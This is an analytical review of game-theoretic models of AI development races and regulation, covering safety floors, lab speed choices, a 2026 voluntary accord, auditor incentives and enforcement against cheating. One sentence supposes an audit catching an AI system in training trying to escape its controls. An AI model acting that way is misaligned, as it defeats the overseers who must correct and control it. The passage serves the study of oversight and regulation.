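In all these simulations, any team is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams in networks where each races and copies only its neighbours. In a grid of 1,024 teams with four neighbours each, the zones barely changed. In networks of 1,000 teams where most had few rivals and some had very many, unsafe development was much less common in the dilemma zone of a short race, especially if a team's rivals also tended to compete with each other. Unsafe development did not disappear, so a floor would still have helped.

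The well-connected teams, or hubs, matter because a team's earnings add up across all its races. A successful hub earns far more than its neighbours, so they copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of rivals, the improvement almost vanished.

They also made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. At a setback risk of 0.5, converting the hubs led many other teams to become safe. At a risk of 0.1, converting them reduced beneficial risk-taking only gradually. In a long race, one permanently safe team in the largest hub was often enough to convert all 1,000 teams, even when they would have earned more by taking risks. In a population without hubs, making 10% of the teams permanently safe had hardly any effect on the rest.

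This suggests that a floor could cover only a few influential companies. In the 2013 model, however, a floor that covered only the leader made disaster more likely, because the rival overtook the leader instead of copying it. At the AI frontier, where a few companies watch each other closely, overtaking seems more likely than copying.

### How much the zones can tell a regulator

The choice between SAFE and UNSAFE is crude, as Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same criticism of its own two-player model and suggests adding an option to pay more attention to safety while continuing development. With only two actions, a floor must either forbid all corner-cutting or do nothing. If teams can mix the actions, an intermediate floor may be better. For example, when v is 1.5 and the setback risk is one third, teams earn the same whether they all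 always play SAFE or all always play UNSAFE, but they would earn 4% more if each played UNSAFE in exactly half the rounds.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a setback harms only the team that causes it. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues defend this kind of assumption by arguing that the risks of AI fall more on individual developers than those of climate change do. But it lets the innovation zone include a 30% chance of disaster, which nobody would accept if the disaster could kill people outside the company.

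The 2019 paper tests shared harm by making a safe team lose some or all of its earnings when an unsafe rival has a setback. This doesn't move the zones in a short race, but the test is weak because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose, and two unsafe teams still don't suffer from each other's setbacks.

Suppose instead that setbacks are independent and any one of them wipes out every team's earnings. If all N teams are unsafe, they keep their earnings with probability (1 − p_r)ᴺ, so being unsafe together is worthwhile only if (1 − p_r)ᴺv > 1. Repeating the earlier comparison for the upper limit gives these dilemma zones for v = 1.5.

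| Who a setback harms | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team that causes it | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Every team | 0.18 to 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.88 |

When harm is shared, the exposure effect shrinks the innovation zone as more teams join. This weakens the argument about over-regulation. Including harm to the public, which these figures still leave out, would weaken it further.

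The assumption that AI companies learn by imitation is also doubtful. The model describes 100 teams that race repeatedly and copy the winners. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and they can't learn from a catastrophe that ends the race for good. But adding competitors raises the setback risk needed for mutual safety whether or not teams imitate each other. If teams calculated their best choice, as in the 2013 model, mutual safety would be a Nash equilibrium in a short race only if the setback risk exceeded 1 − 1/(vN). With a v of 1.5, that threshold is 0.67 for two teams and 0.87 for five.

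Researchers have begun to test how players behave by having people and AI agents play versions of the race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Other models also include regulators and users as players. This matters because a floor that removes the UNSAFE action assumes that the regulator catches every breach.

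## What if the floor controls the wrong thing?

In most of the models so far, competitors can get ahead only by taking less care, so a floor that rules this out leaves them with nothing else to compete on. Real companies make many choices that affect safety, and a rule usually covers only some of them. For example, a company that must spend more on safety may still be free to develop faster, and one that must wait before releasing a system may be free to submit an unfinished one.

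### When companies can still choose their speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models AI labs that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. Each lab chooses its research share, the portion that goes to capability research.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering behind new AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs devote half their computing power to capability research, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

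Going more slowly gives the labs more time to learn to control their systems. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage of development by 64%. But a slower lab also spends longer exposed to the dangers of the systems it already has. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a catastrophe risk of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. The value of a month, V, is the net fall in H from one more month of delay, so if V is 8%, another month lowers H by 0.08.

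A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With N labs, each contributes 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays by a month on its own lowers the total hazard by only V/N.

The delay costs that lab money in two ways. Each month of delay reduces the value of future profits by a fraction r. It also makes the lab less likely to win a commercial prize, because each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. When all N labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). If π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, that month lowers the lab's expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.

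Labs keep speeding up until the benefit of another month's delay equals its cost:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, an r of 0.25% a month and a π of one half, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule set one speed for all the labs, no lab would lose ground by slowing down, and the industry would take the whole hazard into account. The condition would then be V = r, which is 0.25%. The labs would use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%.

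The number of labs affects both terms on the right-hand side. With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Number of labs | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
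| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Four labs would like to go even faster, but they already use all the computing power that doesn't go to safety, so a fifth lab adds no risk. In this version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase in the table comes from racing.

### What a higher safety share achieves

Suppose a regulator makes every lab devote more of its computing power to safety research. This sets a floor on an input but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Gan calculates how three labs would respond.

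| Share for safety | Research share | Risk when labs choose their speed | Risk with a common speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research lowers the risk by only about 21 percentage points, partly because the labs respond by speeding up. They cut their customers' share of computing power from 45% to zero and use the freed computing power for capability research as well as the extra safety work.

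If the labs had kept their research share at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, judging by Gan's figures for more productive safety research, so the extra speed adds about eight percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from how fast the labs were already racing. Extra spending can't fully make up for lost time, because half of what the labs learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Five times the computing power makes them learn only 1.6 times as fast.

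A limit on speed lowers the risk more. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best such rule would lower the risk to 47% with the safety share still at 5%. With no limit on the delay, the best common speed brings the risk below 6% even at a 5% safety share, so raising the share to 25% makes little difference.

Gan doesn't calculate how the number of labs would affect the risk under a higher safety floor, but part of the answer follows from the model. With a 25% floor, three labs already devote all their remaining computing power to capability research. A fourth lab would add to the pressure to race, but the labs would have no more computing power to put into that research. The risk should therefore stay at 53.6%, which is unacceptably high, however many labs join after the third.

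A high enough floor would also limit speed. If labs had to devote 90% of their computing power to safety, they could devote at most 10% to capability research. With 10% for research and 5% for safety, the risk is 52%, and raising the safety share to 90% would lower it further. But labs that used the full 10% for research would have no computing power left to serve customers.

One weakness of the model is that its labs earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, so they readily cut customers off to go faster. Real companies need the revenue, and many would stop well short of a 75% research share. In that case, a fourth competitor could still make the others speed up.

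### When each lab adds its own danger

The total hazard may also grow with the number of labs. Gan analyses a variant in which each lab carries a third of the original three-lab hazard, however many labs there are. The condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

In the main example, the prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it, so π is 3/(3 + N). The right-hand side is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Labs therefore race hardest when there are three. With more than three, each lab's smaller chance of the prize reduces its incentive to race by more than its smaller share of the hazard increases it.

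Labs choose the same speed in this variant whether there are two or five of them, but five labs carry two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. Interpolating between the paper's figures gives a risk of about 56% with two labs and 87% with five. Gan also finds the exposure effect, in which total risk rises with each lab added, from one to five, even where the labs slow down.

### How far to trust the figures

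Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 75% risk with three labs is an input, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. The model shows how strong the competition for the prize would have to be to explain such a race, and what would follow if it were that strong, but it can't show that real labs race this hard.

The problem is smaller with other inputs. If development at full speed carried a 25% risk, a common speed would lower the risk to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ would make a research share of 50% an equilibrium.

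The case for slowing down also depends on labs getting better at safety over time. If they learned nothing, a month's delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems. V would then be negative, and even a common rule would set the highest speed. So someone who doubts that labs would learn much about controlling AI in another year should expect little from a speed limit.

The one other way to slow the race in the model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings to themselves. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see whatever the labs published.

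Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than coordination does. If one of three labs slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three labs slowed to that pace.

### What the White House Accord leaves free

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

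It has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

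This is a floor on procedure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Two companies could therefore pass their audits with very different levels of risk. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could narrow this difference.

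The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Its audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more or better safety research, but in the model, companies would use part of that gain to go faster. When safety research becomes more productive, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the model leaves out monitoring. An audit might find that a system in training was trying to escape its controls, and the company might then stop the training. Labs in the model never learn anything like this. They choose a research share at the start and keep to it, whereas Anthropic has already held back new AI models to work on safety.

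The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Gan points out that such a law would bind the companies but still let each choose its own speed. Competition law would complicate a common speed limit because it restricts what rivals may agree on, and even the meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

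### A waiting period instead of a quality standard

A regulator might try to slow companies down by making them wait before each release. Qi compares this rule with a minimum quality standard in the two-firm race described earlier, where the first to release gets 60% of the market and competition lowers quality at release from 0.91 to 0.51.

If society gives equal weight to a product's value and the harm it does, the best quality standard in this model is about 0.93. Both firms release as soon as they reach it, because waiting longer would not increase their profits. The standard therefore achieves the best outcome for society, as Qi claims.

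To model the waiting period, Qi assumes that a firm must freeze its system when it submits it for review, then wait before releasing it. Qi concludes that firms would submit earlier to make up for the wait. In the example, the first release comes after 8.6 months without any rule. Under Qi's formula, a three-month wait leads firms to submit after 5.6 months, when quality is only 0.37, and release on the original date. Qi calls this the paper's most striking result.

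The proof in Qi's appendix wrongly subtracts the wait from the submission date, even after showing that the wait cancels out. Let a be the date on which the first firm submits its system, A the best later date for its rival, Δ the wait and q the quality at submission. The first firm earns 0.6e^(−r(a + Δ))q(a), and its rival earns 0.4e^(−r(A + Δ))q(A). The wait multiplies both amounts by e^(−rΔ), so it doesn't affect whether a firm would rather lead or follow. The first firm still submits after 8.6 months and quality stays at 0.51, but the public gets the product three months later.

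Qi also argues that a wait would improve quality if firms could keep working on their systems during it. That doesn't follow for a short wait either. A firm could announce its system three months early, continue to improve it and release it on the original date at the original quality. The wait would raise quality only if it lasted longer than the 8.6 months the firm would have taken anyway.

So a short waiting period neither raises nor lowers quality in this model. It could lower quality if a firm had to meet a fixed release date, such as one in a contract, because the wait would leave less time for development. It could also have a benefit that the example leaves out, if reviewers used the time to find and block dangerous systems.

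Qi's extension to more firms has a sounder proof. The first firm to release still gets 60%, and the others share the remaining 40% equally. Adding firms makes each of those shares smaller, so each firm is willing to release earlier to be first. The table applies this rule to the example.

| Number of firms | Quality of first release, no rule | With a three-month wait | With a standard of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
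| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Without a standard, only the first product to reach the market is this poor. Qi has both firms release at the same early date, but under the paper's payoffs, a firm that isn't first does better by waiting until quality reaches 0.91. The danger therefore comes from a single rushed release, and adding firms makes that release worse.

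The standard removes the effect of the number of firms on quality, while the wait does not change that effect. The best level for the standard may still depend on the number of firms. If each release does its own harm and the firms share a market of fixed size, the best standard under an extension of Qi's welfare measure rises from 0.93 with two firms to 0.95 with ten.

These results rely on the assumption that better systems are always less harmful. In Gan's model, more capable systems are more dangerous unless safety knowledge keeps up. If a company could pass a "quality" test by making its system more capable, the test might encourage companies to build the dangerous systems the regulator was worried about.

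A standard also has to be clear enough to apply. Qi points to repeated delays in writing technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, and warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may turn into a delay. In the corrected version of the model, such a delay would not improve the first release.

### A floor on the wrong company

A regulator might set a minimum safety level only for the specialist that adapts a developer's general-purpose AI system, since it is the specialist's product that reaches the public. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak floor of this kind can backfire.

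In the simplest example, the developer raises the system's safety from zero to x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Safety is a score here and can go above 1. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is y, and we can assume the two companies split it equally.

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next unit would cost more than the company's half of the revenue from that unit. The developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

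Now suppose the specialist's product must have a safety level of at least f. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to do it all, at a cost of f². Its revenue is f/2, so it will still make the product if f is at most 0.5. The developer also earns f/2 but spends nothing, so it makes more than its original profit of 0.1875 if f is above 0.375.

Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the safety of the final product. With a floor of 0.4, for example, the developer stops its safety work because it can rely on the rule to make the specialist do that work instead. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the developer's profit rises to 0.2, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.04.

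Higher floors improve the product, but the developer still leaves as much of the work as it can to the specialist. With a floor of 1, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit.

Setting a floor for each company can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, each spends 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and the product becomes twice as safe. Without a rule, each does too little because it pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue. Either would agree to do more if it were sure the other would too, and the floors provide that assurance.

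Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects are common in this type of model. For any split that gives both companies some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety, and some pair of slightly higher floors increases both companies' profits. In another example, with one developer and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while a floor on the developer alone made all three slightly safer.

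Having several specialists can make the problem worse. The next table extends the simplest example to several identical specialists that build on the same model and each have their own customers.

| Number of specialists | Safety without a rule | Floors that reduce safety | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 37% |

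With more specialists, the developer's safety work improves more products, so the developer does more of that work when there is no rule. A badly placed floor can then lead it to cut more safety work. This is another way the number of companies can change what a floor does, though it isn't a racing effect, because the specialists here don't compete with each other.

The argument also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so no floor could make the product less safe. The argument therefore applies better to visible faults, such as a medical chatbot's wrong answers, than to a small risk of catastrophe that customers can't see.

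### What a minimum does to the best products

A floor directly affects only the companies that would otherwise fall below it, but in the 2013 model with private information, it also made stronger teams more careful. Ronnen (1991) looked for similar effects from minimum quality standards in ordinary markets with two firms, and Scarpa (1998) did so with more than two.

A standard model of such a market shows why the number of firms matters. Each firm first chooses its product's quality, q, at a cost of q²/2, and then sets a price. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, with every value from 0 to 1 equally common. Firms choose different qualities because competition between two equally good products would drive their prices to zero.

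With two firms, the better product has a quality of 0.253 and the worse one 0.048. If a regulator requires at least 0.076, the worse product becomes a closer substitute for the better one. The better firm responds by raising its own quality by about 2%, to 0.259, to keep the products distinct.

With three firms, the qualities are 0.253, 0.050 and 0.0095. A standard of 0.015 raises the lowest quality by about the same proportion as before, but this time the best product gets about 0.1% worse. The improved bottom product forces the middle firm to cut its price, which limits what the top firm can charge and makes extra quality less profitable.

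The fall is tiny, and the model includes neither a race to finish first nor a shared disaster. It also assumes customers can see exactly how good each product is. But some AI companies try to attract customers by being safer than their rivals. A floor could encourage the safer of two such companies to improve further, while giving the safest of three a little less reason to exceed the minimum.

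## Does a floor become harder to enforce as competitors multiply?

The earlier results for a safety floor assume that nobody can break it. A real regulator will miss some breaches, and companies will know this. In the 2013 model, the temptation to cheat grows with the number of teams, which makes the floor harder to enforce.

### What a team gains by cheating

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, and a binding floor of m holds all n teams at the same safety level. One team then secretly lowers its safety level by d while the others comply. Nobody seems to have published a formula for what that team gains, but one follows from the payoffs Armstrong and colleagues chose. No journal has reviewed this formula or the earlier results for a floor.

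The breach raises the team's score by d, so its chance of winning rises from 1/n to about 1/n + d/μ. If it wins, its expected payoff is m − d instead of m. If it loses, it still gets (1 − e)m. Winning is therefore worth em − d more than losing, compared with em before, and the gain from the breach is

(1/n + d/μ)(em − d) − em/n = d(em/μ − 1/n) − d²/μ

A small breach of a binding floor always pays. A very large one doesn't, because the team would then often win with a system that causes a disaster. The best choice of d is (em − μ/n)/2, which gains the team

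(μ/4)(em/μ − 1/n)²

For example, with ten teams, a floor of 0.4, and enmity and μ both at 1, a team that cheats by lowering its safety level to 0.25 raises its chance of winning from 10% to 25%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Each of the nine honest teams loses a sixth of its expected payoff, and the catastrophe risk rises from 60% to 64%.

The table shows the gain for two floors, and compares it with what a team expects if it complies. (The exact chance of winning is lower than the approximation by (d/μ)ⁿ/n. This matters only for large breaches with few teams, and the table allows for it.)

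| Number of teams | Gain with a floor of 0.4 | Share of payoff from complying | Gain with a floor of 0.9 | Share of payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.076 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.010 | 13% | 0.122 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.0225 | 56% | 0.160 | 178% |

When the number of teams rises from three to ten, a floor of 0.4 keeps the risk at exactly 60% as long as every team complies, but the gain from breaking the floor becomes twenty times as large. As more teams join, the gain levels off at e²m²/(4μ), or 0.04 for this floor. But the payoff from complying keeps shrinking because more teams share the same chance of winning, so the gain keeps growing relative to that payoff.

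A stricter floor is more tempting to break, because honest teams give up more points to comply with it. A breach also does more harm. With ten teams and a floor of 0.9, a cheating team does best by lowering its safety level to 0.5, which lets it win half the time. One undetected cheat then raises the catastrophe risk from 10% to 30%.

The temptation to go below the floor can be greater when capabilities are public. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, an enmity of 1 and a floor of 0.4, the leader's safety level of 0.7 was just low enough for it to win. If the runner-up goes even slightly below the floor, it wins instead. Its expected payoff rises from 0 to almost 0.4, and the risk rises from 30% to 60%.

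A regulator would struggle to detect such a small breach. A leader that suspected one could not use its whole lead for safety, so openness about capabilities helps less when enforcement is weak. Extra teams add possible cheats. The third-best team can also win if it goes below the floor by slightly more than its distance from the runner-up. With ten teams and a μ of 1, that distance averages only an eleventh of a point.

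### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty deters a breach only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Suppose a regulator detects one breach in ten, the floor is 0.4 and no team knows anyone's capability. With three teams, the penalty must be at least 0.011, which is 8% of a team's expected payoff from complying. With five teams, it must be at least 0.1, or 1.25 times the corresponding payoff, and with ten, at least 0.225, or 5.6 times.

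This assumes that the regulator detects the same proportion of breaches however many teams there are. If it can afford to inspect only one team thoroughly, each team's chance of being inspected falls from a third to a tenth as the number of teams rises from three to ten. The penalty then has to be almost 70 times as large with ten teams as with three. To keep the chance of inspection from falling, the regulator would need a budget that grows with the number of teams.

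All these payoffs are fractions of the prize for building a safe AI first. If that prize were worth a trillion dollars, the penalty of 0.225 would be a fine of $225 billion. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once a fine is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one deters it no further. A fine that deters cheating in a race to build a better chatbot might fail to deter it in a race for a technology that could transform the economy.

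Fines are also weaker if the regulator can collect them only after the race. A disaster already leaves every team with a payoff of 0, and perhaps leaves no regulator, so a fine lowers a cheating team's payoff only if the race ends safely. With ten teams, a floor of 0.4 and one team cheating, the race ends safely about 36% of the time. The fine therefore has to be almost three times as large as one that the regulator can always collect. If only a disaster would reveal the breach, no fine is large enough to deter it.

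### Inspection before release

A regulator could instead inspect the winning system before anyone uses it, and disqualify the team if it went below the floor. A disqualified team loses the prize, so the penalty grows with the value of winning. The inspection also comes before the disaster it is meant to prevent.

With an enmity of 1, a disqualified team gets nothing. If an inspection detects a breach with probability q, a team gains by cheating only if (1 − q) times its expected payoff from undetected cheating exceeds its expected payoff from complying. With ten teams and a floor of 0.4, those expected payoffs are 0.0625 and 0.04, so inspectors have to detect at least 36% of breaches to deter cheating.

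| Number of teams | Detection rate needed, floor of 0.4 | Detection rate needed, floor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 36% | 64% |

The required rate still rises with the number of teams, but it doesn't depend on the size of the prize. The regulator also has to inspect only the winner, so extra teams don't add to its workload. That advantage disappears if many companies release systems, because each system then needs an inspection.

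An inspection before release can't prevent a disaster during training or testing, and its result may be wrong. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence and companies tailoring their systems to the audit among the possible drawbacks of audits. It adds that tests of a system's behaviour can't guarantee safety, and that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. In the calculation above, inspections deter nobody if the inspector can't block the release, even if the inspector detects every breach.

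### Paying auditors to look

If a government relies on private auditors, those auditors need a reason to do the work well. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds auditors to the short race from the evolutionary models. Each AI company must use an auditor, who chooses whether to do high-quality or low-quality work. A high-quality auditor pays an extra cost of 1 and detects unsafe development 60% of the time in the main example. A low-quality auditor detects nothing. A company caught developing unsafely must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

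Companies can see how good their auditor is, but the government can't, so a company can choose to develop safely only if it sees that its auditor is good. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. A bounty pays an auditor for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe development.

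With a payment of 1.2, the auditors' expected profits are as follows.

| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, low-quality auditing is always more profitable. A bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing profitable as long as companies were always unsafe. But companies would then learn to act safely with good auditors, who would have nobody left to catch. In the simulations, auditors stopped investing and companies in the dilemma zone remained unsafe.

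The vigilant incentive pays a high-quality auditor for deterring unsafe development as well as for catching it. If low-quality auditors detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of high-quality auditing. In that case, many, but not all, auditors in the dilemma zone chose high quality. If companies become safe whatever their auditor does, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so audit quality falls until unsafe development returns.

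For companies, the detection rate determines how high the setback risk of unsafe development must be before safe development spreads. The paper's printed payoffs omit the speed advantage from one entry. If it is restored and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, a detection rate of 60% lowers this threshold from 0.78 to about 0.35. That is close to 0.33, the risk above which companies earn more if all of them are safe. A detection rate of 30% lowers the threshold only to 0.65, while a rate of 90% makes safe development spread even where the companies would earn more by taking risks.

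These races have only two companies each, but the model is easy to extend if auditors can shut an unsafe company out completely. When all N companies are safe, each has a 1/N chance of the prize. A lone unsafe company wins v times as fast, but only if it avoids both detection and a setback. Cheating doesn't pay if the detection rate is above

1 − 1/(Nv(1 − p_r))

At a setback risk of 0.6 and a v of 1.5, auditors need to detect 17% of unsafe development with two companies, 67% with five and 83% with ten. As in the 2013 model, companies need closer supervision when they have more rivals.

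*Both eyes open* (2024), the published version, finds that vigilant incentives work less well with ten AI companies in the population than with fifty. This doesn't contradict the point above, because each race has two companies in either case, so population size doesn't change how fiercely they compete. A smaller population only makes their learning more erratic, because chance has a larger effect on which strategies spread.

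Vigilant incentives also depend on the government discovering what auditors miss. If it discovers only a tenth of their failures, a low-quality auditor usually keeps its payment, and the payment has to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. Auditors are also harder to evaluate when deterrence succeeds, because there are few incidents to judge them by.

The published version also tests fines for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster. A large enough fine removes almost all low-quality auditing, except where the risk is very low. But if careful auditors might be fined too, nobody may want the job. An AI company that expects an enormous prize could also offer an auditor more to approve its work than the government offers for careful auditing. Bova and colleagues don't model such bribes, but suggest they would be harder to arrange with many independent auditors than with one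 regulator.

### When regulators and users are players too

A government agency may also prefer saving money to enforcing its rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents an evolutionary model with separate populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

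The next table shows what developers and regulators earn when a user adopts the system. It uses the values from one of the paper's examples, in which precautions and enforcement both cost little.

| Developer's choice | Regulator's choice | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 4 |

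Regulators receive their funding whenever users adopt AI, so they always do better by not enforcing the rules. Developers then do better by being unsafe. Harsher penalties make no difference, because nobody imposes them. Users still adopt an unsafe system if it is better for them than none. Otherwise they reject it, and nobody benefits from the technology.

Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators who catch unsafe developers. Suppose the reward is worth 1.5 after subtracting the cost of punishing the developer. If every user adopts AI, regulators benefit from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This can create an endless cycle in which regulators enforce the rules, developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe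 again. Bounties for private auditors fail for much the same reason.

Enforcement lasts longer if users refuse to adopt AI when its regulator has a bad reputation, because a regulator that neglects its work then loses its funding. In the example, it earns nothing instead of 4, while one that enforces the rules earns 3.5 even if every developer is already safe. In simulations, users' refusal led to safe development and widespread adoption when enforcement cost 0.5, but it failed to do so when enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator's funding. In that case, users also lost access to systems that would have benefited them despite being unsafe.

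Developers in this model don't race each other, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't fully capture competition between AI companies. A higher cost of precautions could represent competition, because a careful developer also gives up part of its chance of winning. If all users adopt AI, developers choose safety only when the share of regulators that enforce the rules is greater than the cost of precautions divided by the penalty. With a cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.5, more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules. If extra rivals raised the cost to 1.2, more than 80% would have to. If the cost rose above 1.5, developers would accept the penalty even if every regulator enforced the rules.

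Users may do some of the checking themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as a decision to check a developer's behaviour less often. Users and developers interact repeatedly, and each group adapts to the other. Easier checking encourages developers to be trustworthy, but if users trust them completely, developers can shift more and more risk onto users. Users can also check only for faults they can see. A customer can notice that a chatbot gives bad advice, but not that its developer has accepted a 2% chance of catastrophe instead of 1%.

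Models of this kind are at an early stage. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues say that few researchers have tried to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulations. They list as open questions whether users' trust slows or speeds up risky races, and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

Competitors may also answer to different governments. The models that include auditors assume that good auditing affects every company equally, but the published version of *Both eyes open* doubts that large economies will enforce rules that would leave them behind their rivals. Alalawi and colleagues suggest modelling competition between groups of regulators, because companies may move to wherever the rules suit them best.

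### What happened when car inspectors competed

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measures how competition affects the enforcement of a legal minimum in a very different industry, vehicle emissions testing. Some American states run their own test centres, but Bennett and colleagues say that most leave the work to private firms. The firm is supposed to enforce the state's limit, while the customer wants the car to pass.

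*Customer-Driven Misconduct* covers 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Firms with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers argue that such misconduct is especially likely when firms can't compete freely on price, because leniency, though illegal, gives them another way to attract customers.

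In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder, two of the same researchers, studied what happened when a state tightened its limits. They found that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. The number of results also dropped suddenly at the legal limit, as would happen if inspectors were helping borderline cars pass. The study doesn't measure the effect of competition, but it suggests that a stricter floor may achieve much less than its wording implies.

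The comparison with AI is only an analogy. The competitors in this study were inspectors, not the parties being inspected, so it is more relevant to having many AI auditors than many AI developers. Its finding is also a correlation, not an experimental result. Thousands of test stations routinely check cars, whereas a few specialists would have to judge AI systems that nobody fully understands. An AI auditor with only three or four possible clients might be even more afraid of losing one, but a government could also watch so few auditors more closely.

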